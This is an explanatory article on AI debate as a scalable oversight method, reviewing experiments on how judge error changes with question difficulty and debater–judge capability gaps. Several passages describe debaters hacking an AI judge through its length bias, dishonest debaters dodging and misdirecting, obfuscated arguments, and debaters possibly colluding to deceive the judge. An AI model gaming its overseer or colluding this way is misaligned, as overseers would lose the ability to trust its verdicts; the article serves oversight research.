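# Extrapolating AI debate error from easier questions and smaller capability gaps

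## What is AI debate, and why extrapolate its error rate?

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions that the supervisor couldn't answer alone. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers. A judge, who may be a human or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides which answer to believe. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate at OpenAI as a training method in *AI safety via debate*. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that an evaluator approves of, and once the evaluator can't tell good answers from bad ones, this training rewards answers for looking good. Researchers call the wider problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that are hard for the supervisor to evaluate scalable oversight.

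How much debate helps depends on how often the judge reaches the wrong verdict. Researchers can measure this error rate on questions they already have answers to, mostly with debaters not much more capable than the judge. They need the error rate for harder questions and much stronger debaters, which so far they can only estimate by extrapolating the trend in those measurements.

### A debate about an ice cube

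*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates they ran between humans in 2019, using short physics puzzles. In one puzzle, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water. When the cube melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise?

A debate on it might go like this, with invented arguments. Debater A has to defend "stays the same", which is correct, and debater B "goes down". In the first round, each writes a short argument without seeing the other's. A argues that a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, so the meltwater exactly fills the space the cube took up below the waterline. B argues that the bubble takes up room below the waterline, and that this room vanishes when the air escapes. In the second round, each has read the other's opening, and A answers the flawed step in B's argument by pointing out that the bubble weighs almost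 nothing, so it pushes aside almost no water. B can insist or change the subject. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge reads the transcript of both sides' arguments and decides for A or B.

By the end of the debate, the only dispute was whether a floating object's size or weight determines how much water it displaces. The judge could decide that without solving the puzzle, and a layperson has a decent chance of getting it right.

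In the original version of the game, the debaters take turns and choose their own answers, which may be the same. Many later experiments assign each debater a side and have both write at once. In another common version, one AI proposes an answer, a second criticises it, and the judge decides whether the answer is right.

### The hope

Irving, Christiano and Amodei based the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." An argument for a wrong answer must contain a bad step. The opponent needs to find only one, and can then force the debate onto smaller and smaller parts of that step until the judge can check what remains. Irving and colleagues compared this with the game of Go. A novice can't tell whether a champion's move was good, but can watch two equally strong players finish the game and count the score.

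They also proved that, in an idealised version where both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to fast computation can reach the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in many long board games. Without a debate, the same judge checking a single proposed solution can handle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. The theorem doesn't cover imperfect debaters or human judges, and they were clear that the claim about lying must be tested empirically in any real setting. They also noted that the debaters must be roughly matched, because a much stronger debater might tell lies its opponent cannot refute.

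The early human debates were a rough test of that claim. Barnes and colleagues found that free-form debates did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them and steered attention away from the weak parts of the argument. In response, the team rewrote the rules, aiming for more than 90% correct verdicts after at most ten minutes of reading.

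### Counting wrong verdicts

The judge error rate is the share of debates in which the judge's verdict is wrong. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had human judges decide debates about short stories that only the debaters could read. The humans were right 88% of the time, an error rate of 12%. AI judges were right 76% of the time, an error rate of 24%.

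Those figures should be compared with the chance floor, the accuracy a judge reaches by guessing, which is 50% when there are two answers. Without any debate, the AI judges scored 48%, about the same as guessing. Accuracy can also fall below the floor when judges start out with false beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) arranged for about half of their human judges to hold a mistaken general view of the topic. These judges as a group were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it, which still leaves an error rate of 42.4%.

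The 50% floor doesn't apply to every version of debate. If the judge has to label one proposed answer right or wrong, and 80% of the proposed answers are right, a judge who approves everything has an error rate of 20% without evaluating any of them. For this reason, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a score that measures performance separately on right and wrong answers and averages the two. Other groups use similar corrections. Two papers' "accuracy" figures may therefore be on different scales, which is a problem for anyone plotting them on one curve.

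The usual baseline for debate is consultancy, in which a single AI, the consultant, argues for one answer unopposed. The judge can usually ask it questions. In the standard form, experimenters make the consultant argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores exactly at chance. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) points out that this probably makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. The paper also compared debate with a tougher baseline, the judge answering alone, and found mixed results.

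Debaters differ in skill as well, and for that researchers borrowed the Elo rating from chess. It is a score fitted to a table of wins and losses, such that the difference between two players' scores predicts how often one beats the other:

win probability = 1 / (1 + 10^(difference/400))

Here the difference is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. A player 100 points ahead should win 64% of the time, one 200 points ahead 76%, and one 400 points ahead 91%, which is odds of ten to one. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. The 10 and the 400 are arbitrary conventions from chess. Only the difference between the ratings matters, so a player rated 1,200 has the same chance of beating one rated 1,000 as a player rated 2,200 has of beating one rated 2,000.

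Papers define a "win" differently. Khan and colleagues had debaters play each other, and a debater won when the judge picked its answer, whether or not that answer was true. A rating based on these wins measures persuasiveness and can be computed without knowing the right answers. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the judge as one player and the debaters as the other. If the judge wins by giving the right verdict, its predicted win probability is its predicted accuracy, and the remainder is its predicted error rate. Error can then be forecast from a gap in ratings, but fitting those ratings requires an answer key.

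### Nobody has the answer key

Experimenters can count errors only where they have an answer they trust. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on mathematics problems with checkable final answers, but kept those answers out of the debate training to imitate a task without them. They argue that developers would have no use for debate on a real task that came with correct answers, because they would train on those answers directly. The tasks they had in mind for debate include summarising very long documents, open-ended research and weighing conflicting values.

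Other experimenters made similar choices. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal used programming problems and logic puzzles because a program can check the solutions, and they described transfer to fuzzier subjects as a hypothesis they had not tested. Khan's team kept only the story questions that every annotator had found unambiguous and had answered correctly when given unlimited time. Barnes and colleagues looked for puzzles that their debaters understood deeply, and had trouble with one about slinkies because nobody on the team could find a compelling explanation of what the slinky does. Selecting questions this way makes sense for getting clean data, but it means that the questions with measured error rates are ones that somebody competent could already settle.

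Strong debaters are also hard to find. In 2018 AI systems were mostly weaker than humans, so Irving and his co-authors suggested letting the debaters see something hidden from the judge, which they described as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". Khan and colleagues did this by hiding stories from the judge. The resulting information gap is easy to set up but only loosely related to the gap that people worry about, since a future model may reason better than its judge even when both have the same information. Khan and colleagues named this as a limitation of their study.

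### Two directions to extrapolate in

The obvious remedy is to measure the judge's error rate at several points, fit a curve and extrapolate, either to harder questions or to larger capability gaps.

Experimenters can extrapolate debate's error rate in two ways. They can keep the same debaters and judge and move to harder questions, or they can keep the same questions and widen the capability gap by using stronger debaters or a weaker judge. The capability gap is how much better the debaters are than the judge at the task or at arguing about it.

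Question difficulty and the capability gap can vary separately, although the situation that people fear combines hard questions with a large gap. Suppose two copies of an AI model argue over whether a long new mathematical proof is sound, and the judge is a slightly older version of the same model. The question is hard for all three, but the gap is tiny. The judge can follow nearly anything the debaters say, so if the verdict is wrong, it is probably because none of them could work out whether the proof is sound. Now suppose two brilliant physicists debate the ice cube question before a twelve-year-old judge. The question is easy for the debaters and the correct explanation fits in two sentences, but the gap is enormous. A wrong verdict here would come from one physicist making a bad argument persuasive, or from the other failing to explain a good one at the child's level. A curve fitted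 to one kind of case gives little reason for confidence about the other.

In real data, how hard a set of questions is depends on who is answering and how difficulty is measured. In one of the pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, the debater model solved 65.2% of the programming problems by itself and the judge solved 52.0%. In another, on visual logic puzzles, the debater solved 62.5% and the judge 12.5%. The two sets are about equally hard by the debater's solve rate, but the logic puzzles are far harder by the judge's. The gap between debater and judge is therefore 13 percentage points on the programming problems and 50 on the logic puzzles. The researchers cautioned that, because the logic puzzles were so much harder than the programming problems, they could not cleanly separate the effect they were studying from broader differences in capability.

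### Debaters that try to get a wrong verdict

Whichever direction we choose, we still have to decide which error rate to extrapolate. Most published figures are averages over debaters that experimenters only prompted to argue a side. These models had also been trained for honesty, among other things, which Kenton and Siegel's group acknowledged may hamper the dishonest side. Carro and colleagues had to require their debaters to keep a consistent position, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have started agreeing with each other.

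A judge's average error rate can understate how often a debater that seeks a wrong verdict will get one. Suppose a judge accepts 1% of arguments for the wrong side, even after hearing the reply. A debater that could try a hundred unrelated arguments and keep the best would find at least one that works about 63% of the time. Training can act as this kind of search because it reinforces whatever has won before. Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. In preliminary training runs by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the critic's replies grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the AI judge was biased toward longer replies. A word limit fixed that, but the team thinks judge hacking is probably what debate training produces by default unless developers restrict the debaters. Debaters might also stop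 opposing each other. Engels and colleagues assumed that theirs would argue in earnest, but noted that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

Debate may fail even with an honest opponent and a careful judge, because a debater can make an obfuscated argument. This is an argument for a wrong answer whose flaw the opposing debater cannot feasibly find, even if they know the answer is wrong. It looks to the judge much like a long honest argument, because almost any step that anyone checks is sound.

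A could win the ice cube debate by pointing to the bad step. An error rate measured on debates like that one reflects opponents who find the flaw. If obfuscated arguments become feasible only past some level of difficulty or capability, called an obfuscation threshold, a curve fitted below that level could look smooth and reassuring but fail to predict the errors above it. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that, as far as they could tell, even a human debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying.

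## What happened to judge error when debaters were made stronger?

In 2023 and 2024, researchers rated AI debaters by skill and checked whether judges made fewer mistakes when the debaters were better. Khan and colleagues found a clear trend towards fewer mistakes. Kenton and colleagues found a weaker trend on some tasks and no clear trend on others, and an experiment at the AI company Anthropic found no strong effect. These experiments used models that are now several generations old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems. It is more useful to ask why errors fell in one setting and barely changed in another.

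### Twenty debaters and a hidden story

Khan and colleagues used questions about science fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset. The stories were about 7,000 tokens long, or very roughly 5,000 words. They picked questions that fewer than half of the annotators could answer after 45 seconds with the story. Each debate set the right answer against the most plausible wrong one.

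Since the judge couldn't read the story, a debater could have made up quotations. To prevent this, the researchers had a program check each quotation against the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and mark it as verified if the words matched. They told the judge to trust only verified quotations. A debater could still mislead by quoting selectively, and its opponent then had to find the omitted passage. Debates ran for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument.

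To get debaters of different skill, the team took four models (GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo from OpenAI, and Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3 from Anthropic) and gave them varying amounts of help, which produced 20 settings. One kind of help was best-of-N sampling, in which the debater writes N versions of its argument (up to 32), a scoring model estimates how likely each is to persuade the judge, and only the top version goes into the debate. Another was critique-and-refinement, in which a model that has read the story writes up to 16 criticisms of a draft, the scoring model picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites the draft. Neither method changes the model's weights, unlike the reinforcement learning that later experiments used.

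The headline accuracies, 76% for AI judges and 88% for humans, come from debates in which GPT-4-Turbo used the best of 16 arguments. Without help, AI judges scored 48% and humans 60%. A GPT-4-Turbo judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between AI judges without help and an AI judge with the story.

### The correct-side advantage

The researchers ran a tournament in which each debater faced four opponents. Each pair debated 291 questions twice, swapping sides the second time, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The researchers used the win rates to give each debater an overall Elo rating for persuasiveness. They then rated each debater as two separate players, one that always argues for the right answer and one that always argues for the wrong answer. The difference between these two ratings is the correct-side advantage.

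Debaters had higher ratings when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters who were more persuasive overall. When each debater argued against a copy of itself on 400 new questions, judge accuracy also rose with the debater's overall rating.

The Elo formula connects these plots. When a debater argues against a copy of itself, the two sides differ only in the answer they defend, so their rating difference in the formula is the correct-side advantage. The AI judges' 76% corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points.

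In this calculation, a debater that became much more persuasive by the same amount on both sides would get a higher rating without changing the judge's error rate. Error fell in this experiment because better debaters improved more when arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one.

Quotations probably explain a good part of that. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker debaters more often supplied quotations that failed the check. When Khan and colleagues had debaters argue without quotations, judges' accuracy fell, and when they allowed only quotations, it rose above its normal level. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, they found that the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations, often missing a passage that would have settled the matter.

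A better debater can fix that kind of mistake, so it makes sense that error fell. But the decline would probably slow once debaters reliably find the best passage. In 25% of the mistaken verdicts the judge had misread the debate or overlooked key evidence, and in 26% the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations (the categories overlap). There is less reason to expect further gains in debating skill to remove these errors.

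### Consultancy went the other way

Khan and colleagues applied the same optimisation to consultants, and the judge's accuracy fell. With the most persuasive consultants, human judges were right 78% of the time and AI judges 54%. As N increased in best-of-N sampling, consultants arguing for wrong answers improved more than those arguing for right ones. The researchers think this is because models trained with human feedback already argue well for right answers and badly for wrong ones, so best-of-N has more room to improve the wrong side and could also find deceptive approaches. In a debate, the same optimisation also strengthens the opponent.

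The team fitted a line to the consultancy results that relates accuracy to the consultant's win rate. Before fitting it, they added a point they had not measured, at a win rate of 100% and an accuracy of 50%. The point is correct, since a judge who always believes the consultant scores at chance. The team drew lines only where the correlation was statistically significant, so the decline doesn't depend on the extra point. But the point pulls the right-hand end of the line toward 50%, which partly determines the slope.

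Debate has no equivalent point, because a debater wins 50% of the time against its own copy however good it is, and Elo ratings have no maximum. Anyone extending the debate trend has to rely entirely on the slope of the measured data.

### How much data the trend rests on

The accuracy trend has 20 data points, but they come from only four models, and the choice of model was the best predictor of how persuasive a debater would be. The debaters also covered a limited range of skill. Chaining together the published win rates under the GPT-4-Turbo judge puts the strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32, roughly 400 Elo points above the weakest, GPT-3.5-Turbo with no help, which means the strongest would beat the weakest about ten times out of eleven. More sampling would not have widened this range much, since GPT-4-Turbo's skill levelled off after best-of-16.

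A bigger limitation is that no debater had a stronger underlying model than the main judge. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, as were the best debaters, and the other debaters were weaker models. The debaters' advantage was access to the story. The team reran the judging with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which are weaker than the best debaters. Accuracy was lower throughout but still rose with debater skill. This is better evidence for the case people want to extrapolate to, where debaters are stronger than the judge.

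In a third role, GPT-4-Turbo scored the candidate arguments in best-of-N sampling, so the debaters were selecting arguments with a copy of their judge. When Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Base as the scorer instead, accuracy was lower and less strongly related to debater skill.

The evidence on human judges comes from three debater settings, whose ratings, averaged over the AI judges, were 141 for GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16, 79 for Claude 2.1 with best-of-4, and −60 for GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16. Humans judged the GPT-4-Turbo debates most accurately, but did about equally well with the two weaker debaters, even though the gap between those two was 139 points, more than twice the gap between Claude and GPT-4-Turbo. The batches of questions also differed between settings. The researchers concluded that humans and AI judges find different things persuasive, so a slope measured with AI judges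 may not transfer to people.

### Nine tasks instead of one

Valentine, one of Khan's co-authors, noted in an online discussion that the team had tested the trend only on QuALITY, and said he would like someone to test it on other datasets. The team's brief trials without hidden text had shown no improvement from debate.

Kenton and colleagues used nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three, including QuALITY, only the debaters could read the article. Five were closed tasks, in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Their subjects included mathematics, formal logic and graduate-level science. The ninth task combined text with images. In the main experiments, Gemini Pro 1.5 debated before four judges of different strength, from the small model Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

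To measure the effect of debater skill, they rated five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and Gemini Pro 1.5 with best-of-4. They sampled 512 pairings of different debaters across the datasets and had Gemini Pro 1.5 judge each debate from opening arguments alone. Each debater took part in about 205 debates on average, compared with more than 2,300 in Khan's tournament, so these ratings are much noisier and a shallow trend would be hard to see in them.

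All five debaters did better when arguing for the right answer. On the tasks with hidden text, this advantage grew slightly with the debaters' overall rating, and judge accuracy rose too. On closed tasks, the advantage showed no clear trend, and neither the debaters' ratings nor the judge's accuracy varied much. Results with Gemini Pro 1.0 as the judge were similar. The team called the overall effect relatively small and took it as a weakly positive sign for debate. Best-of-4 sampling made Gemini Pro 1.5 more persuasive, as measured by its rating, but did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

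They suggest that results differ between tasks because a judge who can't see the article has to rely on the debaters for information, while on closed tasks it can use its own knowledge. Their reading of failed debates points to another reason, which is that better debaters can't do much when the judge rejects a correct rebuttal. They examined 24 closed-task debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly, half about formal logic and half about common misconceptions. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. Poor debating by the honest side accounted for only three of the 24 mistakes.

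The sample is small, and Khan studied human judges while Kenton studied an AI judge, but their findings fit together fairly well. On QuALITY, most mistakes involved a point the debater had failed to make, so improving the debater helped, whereas on the logic puzzles the debater had often already made the relevant point.

### Comparing the slopes

The two studies' gains in accuracy per Elo point can't be compared directly because the studies used different versions of the Elo formula. Khan and colleagues divided the difference in ratings by the usual 400, and Kenton and colleagues divided it by 500. A 100-point lead therefore means a 64% win rate in Khan's study and 61% in Kenton's, and 100 of Kenton's points equal 80 of Khan's. An accuracy gain of 4 percentage points per 100 of Kenton's points would equal a gain of 5 percentage points per 100 of Khan's.

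Converting the scale makes Kenton's slopes 25% steeper, which narrows the disagreement a little. The conversion doesn't affect the finding that judge accuracy covered a narrower range in Kenton's study than in Khan's.

The ratings also depend on the judge. In one of Khan's matches, Claude 2.1 with critique-and-refinement argued against GPT-3.5-Turbo with no help. GPT-4-Turbo gave Claude 86.5% of the wins, which corresponds to a difference of about 320 Elo points. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same arguments from the same debaters and gave Claude 70.5%, or about 150 points, so the weaker judge was less sensitive to the difference between them. Slopes per Elo point measured with different judges are therefore in different units, even if both studies use 400 in the formula.

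### A trend that failed to appear

Radhakrishnan (2023) looked for the same relationship slightly earlier, in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. This experiment also hid QuALITY passages from the judge, and all its models were versions of Claude 2. Each debater wrote a single opening argument without seeing the opponent's. Radhakrishnan used reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling to make the debaters more persuasive, and both raised their ratings. But on 500 questions kept out of training, Radhakrishnan found no "strong effect" of debater rating on judge accuracy.

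Judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% during the experiment. However, those figures are averages over all the debaters, and they compare successive versions of a judge that Radhakrishnan was training on the correct answers. The rise shows that the judge improved, but not whether stronger debaters help it.

Later papers disagree about what this experiment found. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) cites it as finding that training debaters did not significantly raise accuracy, but Kenton and colleagues say that it and Khan's study both found a stronger effect than their own. Radhakrishnan's description of the results is much closer to the first account.

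The trend appeared for Khan's team but not here, even though both used the same dataset. Radhakrishnan thought the likely reason was the capabilities of the models at the time. That may be part of it, but Khan's team found the trend even with a weak judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo. The single round of argument here is an unlikely explanation, because Khan's AI judges did at least as well after one or two rounds as after three.

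The choice of debaters may matter more. Radhakrishnan compared versions of one model, which probably differed less in skill than Khan's four models. The comparison between Gemini Pro 1.5 with and without best-of-4 also used only one model, and it too showed no significant gain in accuracy. Khan and colleagues did report a rise in accuracy among best-of-N debaters specifically, but they combined Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo in that analysis. Replacing a debater with a better model may help the judge more than making the same model more persuasive, but none of these experiments cleanly separates the two effects.

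The original hope for debate was that an honest debater could refute a lie, but two of the three experiments measured debater skill without any rebuttals. Khan's debates had rebuttals, yet extra rounds didn't make the judge more accurate. Kenton and colleagues suggested that pointing out the flaws in an opponent's argument may give no advantage on QuALITY. The fall in error could come mostly from debaters presenting better evidence in their openings. If so, it is weak evidence about whether stronger debaters will be able to expose each other's mistakes.

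### What a straight line would predict

Where researchers found a trend, judge error fell as debaters improved. Khan and colleagues cautiously concluded that even stronger debaters could make non-expert judges more accurate.

Suppose, using invented ratings, that debaters rated 0 have a correct-side advantage of 100 points and debaters rated 150 have an advantage of 200. The judge's predicted error rate is then 36% with the weaker debaters and 24% with the stronger ones. If every further 150 points of rating adds another 100 points of advantage, the error rate falls to 9% at a rating of 450 and to under 2% at 900. Taken literally, this extrapolation implies that debate keeps getting safer as AI systems get more capable.

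The prediction holds only if the correct-side advantage keeps growing. If debaters past some level improve equally on both sides, the error rate stops falling. If they improve more at defending wrong answers, for instance because they have learned to make obfuscated arguments, the error rate starts rising. Debaters would keep becoming more persuasive in all of these cases, so their overall ratings wouldn't show which case applied. On questions nobody has answered, developers can compute only the overall ratings, because measuring the correct-side advantage requires an answer key.

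Khan's and Kenton's teams also compared judges of different strength on the same debates, and the weaker judges usually made more mistakes. In Kenton's study, Gemma 7B did no better with debate than without it, even when the article was hidden. Making the debaters stronger and making the judge weaker both widen the capability gap, but in these experiments stronger debaters tended to lower the error rate and weaker judges tended to raise it. These results therefore don't mean that a larger gap is safer in general.

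## Can the gap between judge and debaters be put in one number?

Plotting judge error against the capability gap requires choosing a measure of the gap. Stronger debaters and weaker judges both widen the gap but have opposite effects on judge error, which is a problem for any measure that records only the difference between them. Researchers have also used at least five measures of that difference, and two models that look evenly matched on one can look very uneven on another.

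### Five ways to measure the gap

Hiding information from the judge creates a gap that is easy to control, but it leaves out differences in reasoning, and the gap can't grow once the judge sees nothing. Valentine thought hidden text was a good setup for the models of the time. Once GPT-5 came out, he wanted someone to test debates with GPT-4 as the judge and nothing hidden. If those debates didn't help GPT-4 on tasks where GPT-5 was much better, he would count that against debate.

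Hiding more from the judge doesn't always cause more errors either. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes an experiment that varied the judge's size separately from its knowledge of the subject. A judge with 70 billion parameters was almost always right even when it knew nothing about the subject and could check nothing. Letting the judges check a limited number of facts raised their failure rate by up to 7.5 percentage points.

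Benchmark scores cover more kinds of ability. Carro and colleagues used public leaderboards to choose a strong debater and weaker judges, arguing that general benchmarks capture many differences between models at once, including persuasiveness. Leaderboards are fine for ranking models but less useful for measuring the size of the gap, because nobody knows how many benchmark points of difference lower a judge's accuracy by one point, and because most leaderboards don't rank people.

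A solve rate is the share of questions a model answers correctly by itself, so it is at least specific to the task. But it can't go above 100%, and it measures the wrong skill for a judge, who only has to recognise a correct solution, not produce one.

Elo ratings can measure persuasiveness, but a tournament between debaters rates only the debaters, so it gives no distance between them and the judge.

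The remaining option is to measure how well a model tells right answers from wrong ones when another model supplies the answer. Judges and debaters can both take this test. Elasky and colleagues ran it alongside solve rates, and at least one pairing had a gap on one measure but not the other.

### Same solve-rate gap, different result

Their experiments used the version of debate in which a critic responds to a proposed answer, and the critic was free to agree with it. The proposer and critic both had higher solve rates than the judge, and they argued for two rounds. All three saw the same material. The code tasks were 976 programming-contest problems from the CodeContests+ dataset. The logic tasks were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The baseline was a consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer without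 a critic. This is fairer than the usual baseline because the proposer never has to argue for an answer it would reject.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1. To compute it, take the right answers first. Precision (P) is the share of the answers labelled right that really were right, and recall (R) is the share of right answers that the judge labelled right. They combine into

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

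Macro-F1 is the average of a judge's F1 score on right answers and its F1 score on wrong answers. A judge that approves every answer when 80% are right gets an F1 of 0.89 on right answers and 0 on wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.44.

The table gives the solve rates of the five pairings and the change in macro-F1 when debate replaced consultancy. Alibaba makes the Qwen models, and gpt-oss models are OpenAI's open-weight models.

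| Debater and judge | Task | Solve rates | Gap (percentage points) | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 8.5 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | 8.7 | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | 13.2 | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5%, 28.8% | 31.7 | +15.7 |
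| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5%, 12.5% | 50.0 | +14.0 |

The larger Qwen pairing and the gpt-oss pairing have almost the same gap in solve rates, yet debate helped the Qwen judge a lot and didn't detectably help the gpt-oss judge. The smaller Qwen pairing has a wider gap and gained nothing either. On logic, the gap was four to six times as wide as in the larger Qwen pairing, but the gain was about the same. No sensible curve fits these five points. With a simpler judge prompt, the larger Qwen pairing gained only 7.3 points, which the researchers treat as the more reliable figure, so the gains range from about 7 to 16 points.

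Labelling skill accounts for the difference much better. Although gpt-oss-20B solved fewer problems than Qwen3.5-35B, it was better at labelling answers without help, with a macro-F1 of 0.79 against 0.66. This comparison is rough because the two models labelled answers from different proposers. The unaided gpt-oss score was already close to the 0.83 that Qwen reached with a critic's help.

### When a critic helps

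Elasky and colleagues propose a two-part condition. The critic must be better at labelling answers than the judge is when the judge sees only the answer, and the judge must check the critic's claims rather than just summarise them. On gpt-oss, the critic was slightly worse than its judge, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was better by only 0.7 points.

To test the second part, the researchers reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached a correct verdict and recorded whether it had worked through the problem itself. In the three pairings that gained, judges did this in at least 91% of the reviewed debates. With a critic, the gpt-oss judge's rate fell from 67–82% to 16–31%, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 61–67% to 25–53%.

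This account is more plausible than a gap in solve rates, but it rests on only five pairings. A random ranking of the pairings would put the three that gained in the top three places one time in ten. Elasky and colleagues also examined other measures that didn't fit, and trying several makes it more likely that one will fit by chance. They call their condition a hypothesis and warn about the small number of pairings. Both parts of the condition failed in the same two pairings, so the data can't show whether either part would matter without the other.

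A gap in labelling skill also depends on the judge's prompt. The original prompt told judges to be sceptical of the proposer and to build their own check. When the researchers removed these few paragraphs of instructions, Qwen3.5-35B's macro-F1 for labelling answers without help rose from 0.66 to 0.75. The much larger Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.80 with the original prompt, so simplifying the prompt improved the score by more than half as much as switching to the larger model. But on gpt-oss-20B, the simpler prompt lowered the score.

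Switching to the larger judge also raised macro-F1 from 0.69 to 0.81 with consultancy, but left it at about 0.83 with debate. Debate's benefit over consultancy was 14 points with the weaker judge and 3 with the stronger one, so plotted against the gap it would slope upwards, while the judge's performance after a debate would be flat. This matters for extrapolation because people who ask whether debate "still works" at a larger gap could mean either measure.

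The flat line probably reflects the critic more than the judge. In the pairings that improved, judges who saw the critic's view ended up within 3 points of the critic's macro-F1. Extending the line would therefore mostly predict the accuracy of future critics that are free to give their own view, rather than how well a judge handles a critic arguing for a wrong verdict.

Elasky and colleagues recommend comparing critic and judge on the questions where developers intend to use debate, but this too needs an answer key.

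### Humans and small models at the same end of the axis

Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater throughout and varied the judge. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people. One debate was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded exploratory research into them. Each side wrote three arguments of at most 100 words. Nothing was hidden from the judge. They estimated that the capability gap was largest for humans and three small open models, and smallest for proprietary models such as GPT-5.2.

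The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% among human judges is based on 92 people. The rest of the 507 participants were in other conditions, such as consultancy and group deliberation. With so few judges, the margin of error on the 57.6% is about 10 points. Judges who began with the mistaken general view improved more (from 20.0% to 44.4%) than those who began with the correct view (from 61.7% to 70.2%).

The small open models, supposedly at the same end of the axis, showed the opposite effect. When the researchers gave them no starting belief, all three became less accurate after the debate. The fall was statistically significant only for Google's Gemma-3-4B, which dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%.

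Results also differed between judges when the capability gap was small. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall narrowly missed significance. The accuracy of the other three proprietary models didn't change significantly. Because GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started with almost equal accuracy, measuring the gap with a task-specific test instead of leaderboards would have put them at about the same distance from Opus 4.5, and wouldn't have predicted which one debate would help.

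Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate may work best at an intermediate gap. The small models may be too weak to evaluate the arguments, and Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debater in capability to learn much from it. Humans are an obvious exception, because they benefited even though their gap was presumably the largest. GPT-5.2 also fits the idea poorly, because it is newer and generally stronger than Claude Sonnet 4 and so should have been even closer to the debater.

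Some of the contrast comes from different starting points. The models had probably learned many of the facts in training, which left them less room to improve than people who began below 50%. The researchers tried to even this out by telling model judges to hold a general view that was correct in half the cases. Starting near 50%, GPT-4o gained 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10, but GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed. But a model told to hold a view isn't much like a person who holds one. The instructions also told the judge to revise its view if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how models handle conflicting instructions.

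This is a problem for researchers who want to measure a trend with cheaper model judges and then apply it to people. The direction of the effect differed between humans and the models in the same gap category, so researchers couldn't correct for the difference by shifting a model's curve up by a fixed amount, as they could if humans were always, say, ten points more accurate. A researcher who used the capability gap to choose a stand-in for people would have picked one of the small open models, whose accuracy fell.

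Carro and colleagues used only one debater, so their human results give one point on the curve and no slope. Khan and colleagues' human judges saw debaters at three skill levels, which gives a slope, but an uncertain one. A better test would put the same questions to people with similar starting beliefs and use debaters of many different strengths.

### A minimum ability for judges

A gap measures the judge only relative to the debaters. Irving and Askell, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), suggested that the judge's absolute ability might matter more. They thought a judge who can follow an argument and drop a bias once someone points it out would do better with debate than alone. A judge with too much confirmation bias might accept misleading evidence and reject the explanation of what is wrong with it, so debate would make that judge worse. If so, debate would work only for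 judges above some minimum ability.

They said this was only intuition and that they didn't know which side of the line people were on. They added that the intermediate region might be very wide, or that the minimum might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall short on many of them. This idea differs from the obfuscation threshold, which concerns flaws that the opposing debater can't find.

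If a judge needs some minimum ability, the gap alone can't predict error. A judge and its debaters could improve together until the judge passed the minimum, with the gap unchanged. The same judge and debaters could also start failing on harder questions that have a higher minimum.

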